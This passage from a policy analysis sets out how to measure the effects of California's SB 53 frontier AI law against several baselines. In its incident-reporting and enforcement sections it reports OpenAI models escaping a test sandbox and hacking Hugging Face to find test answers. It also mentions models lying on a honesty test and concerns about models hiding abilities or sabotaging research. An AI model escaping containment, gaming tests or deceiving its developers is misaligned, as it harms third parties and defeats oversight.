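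But the burst ended with the Seoul deadline. In early 2025, developers published about seven frameworks in three months. An evaluator who extended that pace to the end of the year would have predicted 33 frameworks, but there were twelve. Developers seem to have been keeping a promise with a deadline rather than joining a steadily growing movement.

Developers also added to their existing frameworks. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, request external reviews of its risk reports. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at no greater cost. Commitments that depend on what rivals do can therefore spread improvements as well as retreats.

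Regulation may have caused some of this growth. For example, Google probably added manipulation risk to its framework because of the EU code, so that addition does not belong in a projection of what Google would have done without the EU's rules.

Negligence law could also keep voluntary practice in place. Wildeford points out that courts often judge whether a company was careless by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers run a particular test, a developer that stops running it takes a legal risk even if no AI law requires the test. But this pressure is weaker if several developers stop together, and it does not hold companies to every kind of promise. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

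### How a law could stop a retreat

Under a purely voluntary policy, a developer can break its promises or rewrite them. SB 53 mainly restricts breaking them, by requiring a developer to follow its own framework. The developer can still change the framework, but it must then publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

A developer can thus still retreat from its commitments, but must do so openly. That could matter if, as Wildeford describes, companies quietly abandon them when the market or their strategic interests change. But this openness depends on someone noticing when a company ignores its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the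 attorney general's suspicions.

A law could also stop retreats indirectly by requiring every developer to keep strong safeguards. No rival could then release a dangerous model without them, so OpenAI would have no grounds to use its adjustment clause. SB 53 does little to stop retreats this way because it sets no minimum standard.

Making promises enforceable might instead lead companies to promise less. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance of failing to keep an ambitious promise, and a 20% chance that the state would then discover and punish the failure. With the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine is $60,000, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The fine alone should therefore not change what the company promises, though cautious lawyers and the publicity of a state lawsuit might.

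### Revisions made after SB 53

SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, which it did less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The law's duty to publish changes also added little, because Anthropic's 2025 policy already committed it to publishing revisions in advance and logging the differences.

It is harder to tell whether the law encouraged the retreat. Anthropic cites competition, uncertain tests and politics as its reasons, not the risk of penalties. But the company keeps its legal commitments in a separate compliance framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic says it does this to keep the policy focused on its main safety measures, and because laws define catastrophic risk differently. The separation may also mean that California can enforce the compliance framework but not the more ambitious policy.

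OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026. It said that its Preparedness Framework would remain the basis of its safety work, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the EU code.

If companies were promising less because of the law, we would expect OpenAI's compliance document to be noticeably weaker than its Preparedness Framework, but in important respects it is not. The document defines its two higher levels of biological risk in almost the same words as the thresholds that METR quotes from the Framework. It also states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, a promise that SB 53 does not require. However, OpenAI has wide discretion in applying this promise because it decides what level of risk is acceptable.

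The document also covers manipulation again, thirteen months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework. This is the best evidence in these revisions that regulation can lead a company to readdress a risk it had dropped. The EU code is the more likely cause, since it names harmful manipulation as a risk. The reversal is modest, because OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no risk levels for manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

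A more specific sign that enforceability may be discouraging promises is a developer weakening its written commitments without changing its practice. For example, it might replace "we will test every two months" with "we will test regularly" in its compliance document but continue to test every two months.

### Setting low, middle and high projections

With so few developers, an evaluator can project each company's practice separately and add up the results. The low, middle and high projections refer to the level of voluntary practice without the law, so the law's estimated effect is largest under the low projection.

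| Projection | What it assumes | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Some developers stop or weaken the practice | A clause that permits retreat, missed reports, cuts to testing budgets, a close rival that has already retreated |
| Middle | Each developer continues as it was | Stable practice over several model releases, existing contracts, systems already built and paid for |
| High | More developers adopt the practice, or existing ones improve it | A dated public promise, staff already hired for the work, improvements that began before anyone expected the law |

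In the example of the ten developers, suppose that three of the eight that publish reports have policies allowing them to stop if rivals do, and that their closest rival has already stopped. The low projection is then five, and the middle projection is eight. If one of the other two developers has promised to start publishing by a certain date, the high projection is nine. The observed figure is eight, so the law's effect lies between −1 and +3.

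An evaluator can also assign a probability to each projection. If the low and middle projections get 40% each and the high one gets 20%, the average is seven developers without the law, so the law's effect is one developer. This average depends heavily on the probabilities, which are largely guesses, so the evaluator should publish all three projections beside it.

The projection has to keep other laws in place. If California had rejected SB 53, companies that signed the EU code would still have needed safety frameworks and model cards, but, as Transformer noted, the code does not require them to publish these in full. In a low projection for SB 53, signatories might therefore keep their frameworks but publish less of them. Meta did not sign the code, so its public framework might have been easier to abandon.

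Evidence from after a law takes effect needs care. If competition would have led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause even without SB 53, the low and middle projections should include that change, and the law had no effect on the promise. The high projection could assume that Anthropic would have kept the promise without SB 53, which would make the law's effect negative. Anthropic's account supports the first assumption, but companies are not impartial when explaining why they dropped a promise.

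Promises outside a law's reach can help evaluators choose between the projections later. If OpenAI weakened its Preparedness Framework over the next two years but kept the matching promises in its compliance document, that would support a low projection and suggest that enforceability had kept those promises in place. If both documents stayed the same, the middle projection would look more plausible. The comparison would mislead if OpenAI had only changed which document covered its safety work, so the evaluator would also need to check what its staff were doing.

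## Evaluating California's frontier AI law from several baselines

California's SB 53 is a good test case because its duties had different starting points. When the governor signed the law, large developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but the state had no system for receiving their incident reports. An evaluator who gives one verdict on the whole law has to average a duty that changed practice very little with others that required something new.

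### Who the law covers

The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones have to publish a framework.

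Revenue is fairly easy to check, but computing power is harder, and published estimates disagree. Brookings names five companies as covered but says that no existing model reaches the threshold, in which case the law would cover no one. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, counted three models above the threshold, including models from OpenAI and xAI. In July 2026, six months after the law took effect, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) still advised companies to work out whether they were covered.

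A reasonable working list has six developers: five that Brookings names (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) plus xAI. The evaluator should settle the list before counting, then repeat the count with a shorter list and a longer one. The law's definitions don't depend on where a developer is based, so a longer list might include Alibaba, if it has trained a large enough model. Alibaba had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so adding it would change the count from six out of six to six out of seven.

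The definitions may change too. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state makes in implementing the law. If the evaluator's list of companies changed with the law, adding a company without a framework would make companies' practices appear to have worsened.

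A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about its compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Under the whistleblower rules, employees themselves can sue, and the court can award legal fees to those who win.

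### Counting published frameworks

This is how many of the six developers had published a safety framework on each date, and how far the count had risen by 3 June 2026, when it stood at six:

| Baseline | Developers with a framework | Rise by June 2026 | What the rise includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2023 | 0 | 6 | Everything since just before the first framework |
| 20 May 2024 | 3 | 3 | Everything since just before the Seoul commitments |
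| 31 March 2025 | 5, plus a draft | 1 | Everything since the Seoul deadline, including SB 53's passage |
| 28 September 2025 | 6 | 0 | Signature, application and enforcement |
| 31 December 2025 | 6 | 0 | Application and enforcement |

The three frameworks in May 2024 were those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and Microsoft had published theirs by March 2025. By then xAI had published only a draft, which Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes as largely placeholders. xAI published the full version in August. The June 2026 figure assumes that Microsoft kept the framework METR listed in December 2025, because the Future of Life Institute found current frameworks at the other five companies but did not grade Microsoft.

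The rise of six since August 2023 measures how far publication spread over almost three years, for all reasons combined, and the rise of three since May 2024 measures the same for the period after Seoul. Neither is an estimate of SB 53's effect. The rises since the law was signed and since it began to apply are both zero, so neither event added a developer to the count.

The best of these baselines for estimating the effect of California's decision to adopt the law is 31 March 2025. Developers had much less reason to expect this particular duty before June, when the state's working group published its final report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. AGORA dates the bill's introduction to 7 January, which would make even March too late if developers had expected the duty from then on.

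From that baseline, only xAI's status changed. It published its full framework while the bill was in the legislature, but also six months after the deadline it had accepted by joining the Seoul commitments, and shortly after the EU code appeared. SB 53 may therefore have added one developer or none to those with frameworks, assuming the other five would have kept theirs without it.

The result does not depend much on which companies are counted. With only the five that Brookings names, the rise from March 2025 is zero. Adding Amazon and Nvidia to the six increases the early rises to eight and five, but the rise from March 2025 is still one and the last two are still zero, because METR's index already included both companies' frameworks by then.

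### When the count has no room to rise

All six developers in the count already publish frameworks, so the count can't rise. In the law's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as best practice, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. By the legislators' account, then, the main thing to measure is the frameworks' content.

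A simple checklist doesn't help much in evaluating SB 53. Five elements in METR's December 2025 comparison roughly match some of the ten subjects the law requires a framework to cover: capability thresholds, safeguards for deployed models, security of model weights, accountability and updates. All six developers had these five elements before the law applied. The three elements that xAI lacked (conditions for halting development, drawing out a model's full abilities, and the timing of tests) are not among the law's ten subjects.

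Graded scores leave more room to show change. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can use their percentages to track whether frameworks improve or get worse as companies revise them. An evaluator could apply the same 65 criteria to the versions in force in early 2027. The law also covers how developers manage risks from models they use only internally, which METR's list does not treat separately, so the evaluator would have to score the 2025 frameworks afresh on that subject.

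The Future of Life Institute graded five of the six developers in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of its index, which fall on either side of the law's first months. Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change. These overall grades are weak evidence of SB 53's effect on safety because they also cover benchmark results, privacy and research, and the summer edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents. The grades for safety frameworks alone would be a fairer comparison.

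Descriptions of progress also need to be checked against earlier documents. The summer 2026 index says that Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework. But METR had already recorded manipulation and misalignment in that framework by December 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added such sections during 2025. An evaluator who dated the manipulation and misalignment additions to the index's publication would attribute to the law changes that Google DeepMind had made before it applied.

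### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It wrote that much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Because Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, an evaluator counting developers with a framework would include it both before and after, while one counting documents would see an increase from one to two.

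But the new compliance framework did add to the voluntary policy then in force. METR's summary of that policy lists three kinds of threat: weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations, and AI that does AI research by itself. The framework also covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and explains how Anthropic responds to safety incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to address both subjects, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic gave sabotage its own category in the voluntary policy about two months later. This order is some evidence that the law prompted Anthropic to write the commitment down, though its staff may already have been testing for sabotage.

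Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, considers Anthropic's compliance framework a step backwards. In her reading, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic would pass almost any audit of whether it followed the document. If she is right, Anthropic's promises to the state are weaker than those it had been making to the public.

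Scoring Anthropic's two documents separately would show how much weaker the compliance framework is. For each criterion, the better of the two scores measures what Anthropic promises, and the compliance framework's score measures what the company has put forward as legally binding. Before 2026, no California law required the company to follow any of its promises, so a law could raise the second score from zero without changing the first.

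### Reports at release

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In that report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. A model card counts as the report if it contains this information.

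Large developers published model cards before 2026, but inconsistently, so the right unit to count is the release, not the company. An evaluator would list every major release by the six developers in 2025 and 2026, then check whether a report appeared by the release date and which of the four summaries it contained. If 12 of 20 releases in 2025 had complete reports and 18 of 20 did in 2026, the share would have risen from 60% to 90%. (The numbers are invented, because the existing scores are by company and use different criteria.)

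Deciding what counts as a release is hard. Under SB 53, each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could therefore improve its record by classifying more releases as minor.

Google's update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, released on 12 February 2026, shows the difficulty. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done more safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, the report came a week late, but if Google's account is correct, the update didn't need a new one.

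An evaluator should therefore use the same definition of a release in both years, regardless of the definitions in the companies' frameworks. Defining a release as a model that raises scores on a few chosen tests by a set amount would be enough. Most of the evidence from 2025 is still available, so this baseline can be reconstructed, though it would take a lot of work.

### Incident reports

The duty to report incidents has a much clearer baseline. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 ordered the office to set up the system for receiving these reports, so no reports had been filed through it on any of the five baseline dates, and the increase is the same whichever date the evaluator chooses.

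Anticipation is also a minor concern, because a company could draft its procedures early but could not file reports through a system that did not yet exist. Developers might have voluntarily told other authorities about some of the same events, so the effect on what governments as a whole knew could be smaller than the number of reports suggests.

Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The baseline for this duty is equally clear.

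The period after the law took effect is harder to evaluate because both kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's first annual summary of anonymised, combined incident data isn't due until January 2027. In December 2026, evaluators therefore know the baseline but not the result, the reverse of the usual problem.

A low number may also mean very little, because the law defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from loss of control. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, requires no injury, but the deception must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

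In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the hacking test they were taking. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

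It is debatable whether the exclusion applies to OpenAI's test, because it appears only in the fourth category and covers evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Evaluators should record the state's interpretation and its date, because a broader interpretation in 2027 could lead to more reports even if developers' behavior doesn't change.

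Public disclosures cannot replace the missing figures. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September 2026 OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. That is a large increase in disclosure during the law's first year, but the notices followed a string of hacks and went to affected organisations rather than through SB 53's reporting system. A company's reporting procedure, with the date it came into use and the names of the staff responsible, would be better evidence of the law's effect.

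### Whistleblower protection

Protection for employees who report dangers falls somewhere between frameworks and incident reports. Before anyone drafted SB 53, California already banned employers from retaliating against people who reported suspected violations of the law, and its attorney general ran a hotline, so the baseline for those protections was well above zero.

SB 53 adds protection for employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share reports with directors every quarter. These rules cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill.

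An evaluator should therefore ask about each part separately. A company might have had an anonymous channel for years but never sent monthly updates, in which case only the updates are new. The Future of Life Institute's survey includes 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, and four of the six developers answered it in 2026. xAI did not, and Microsoft was not among the companies graded. Repeating the questions would track the four companies' answers over time, but a policy's wording does not show how a company acts in practice. The index found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

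Duball relays a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, so the dismissals are weak evidence about whether the new protection works. The attorney general's summary of whistleblower reports is due from January 2027.

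### Alleged breaches and the state's response

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

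In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests showed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Several outside critics found the wording clear. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

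Two months earlier, the same conduct would at worst have broken a promise. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week later and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Drew reported the apparent violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the same week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

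If an evaluator counts alleged violations of SB 53, the total before 2026 is zero by definition, so any later allegation looks like a deterioration. The evaluator should instead count departures from a company's own framework, whether or not they were illegal at the time. That count still depends on how hard people look, and watchdogs have more reason to look now that a breach can lead to a penalty. The evaluator should therefore search the same sources equally thoroughly for both periods.

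California was still building its capacity to enforce SB 53. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme. The law had been enforceable since 1 January, but a developer weighing its chances of being caught might have cared more about when the programme had staff than about that date. Bonta's investigation of xAI at the time concerned nonconsensual sexual images, which SB 53 does not cover.

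By the end of September, Bonta had also opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). This puts real pressure on a covered developer, but an investigation is not a finding of a breach. Because the state had said that the incident did not need reporting under SB 53, the subpoena is weak evidence that the reporting duty is working.

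The incident may also lead California to amend SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law, now wanted it to require monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI said it had already spent heavily on such safeguards. If California adopts the idea in 2027, a baseline from that year will include precautions that OpenAI took because of its own accident, so evaluating the amendment would require measurements that start now.

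### Reporting the result

A reader should be able to see every baseline at once, including the ones the evaluator did not choose. For SB 53, the table would look like this:

| Duty | Aug 2023 | May 2024 | Mar 2025 | 28 Sep 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Latest | Possible effect of adopting SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6, plus a draft | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 or 1 developer |
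| Publish a report with each release | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Unknown; baseline recoverable |
| Report incidents to the state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not yet public | Every report filed |
| Send the state summaries of internal risks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Confidential | Every summary sent |
| Run an anonymous channel on the law's terms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; older law covers part |

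The table needs a short statement with it, naming the chosen effect and the assumed counterfactual:

The effect estimated here is that of California's decision to adopt SB 53 on six developers up to 3 June 2026, with 31 March 2025 as the main baseline. In the assumed counterfactual, California adopts no such law, the EU rules and the Seoul commitments stay as they are, and the five developers that had frameworks keep them. On these assumptions, the decision led at most one additional developer to publish a framework. If two of the five would have withdrawn their frameworks without the law, the effect is two or three developers. The effect on incident reporting is all the reports filed under the new system, the number of which is not yet public.

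The last sentence of the framework result is most useful to readers who doubt the counterfactual, because they can replace "two" with their own guess and work out the answer.

Most of the mistakes an evaluator could make with SB 53 leave a visible sign:

| Error | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Taking the baseline too late | The score is already at or near its maximum before the law applies |
| Crediting the law with older changes | Most of the rise came before anyone had proposed the duty |
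| Counting documents instead of developers | The total rises when one company splits its policy in two |
| Letting the list of companies change | The number of developers differs between the "before" and "after" columns |
| Letting companies define the outcome | Reporting rates improve while companies classify more releases as minor |
| Comparing legal breaches with broken promises | The count of violations is exactly zero until the day the law applies |
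| Reading few incident reports as safety | Serious incidents appear in the press but fall outside the legal definition |
| Treating secrecy as absence | The zeros cluster in duties that companies perform in private |
| Crediting one law with another's enforcement | The investigation concerns conduct that the law does not cover |
| Giving one verdict for the whole law | A single average combines duties that started at zero with duties that started at 100% |
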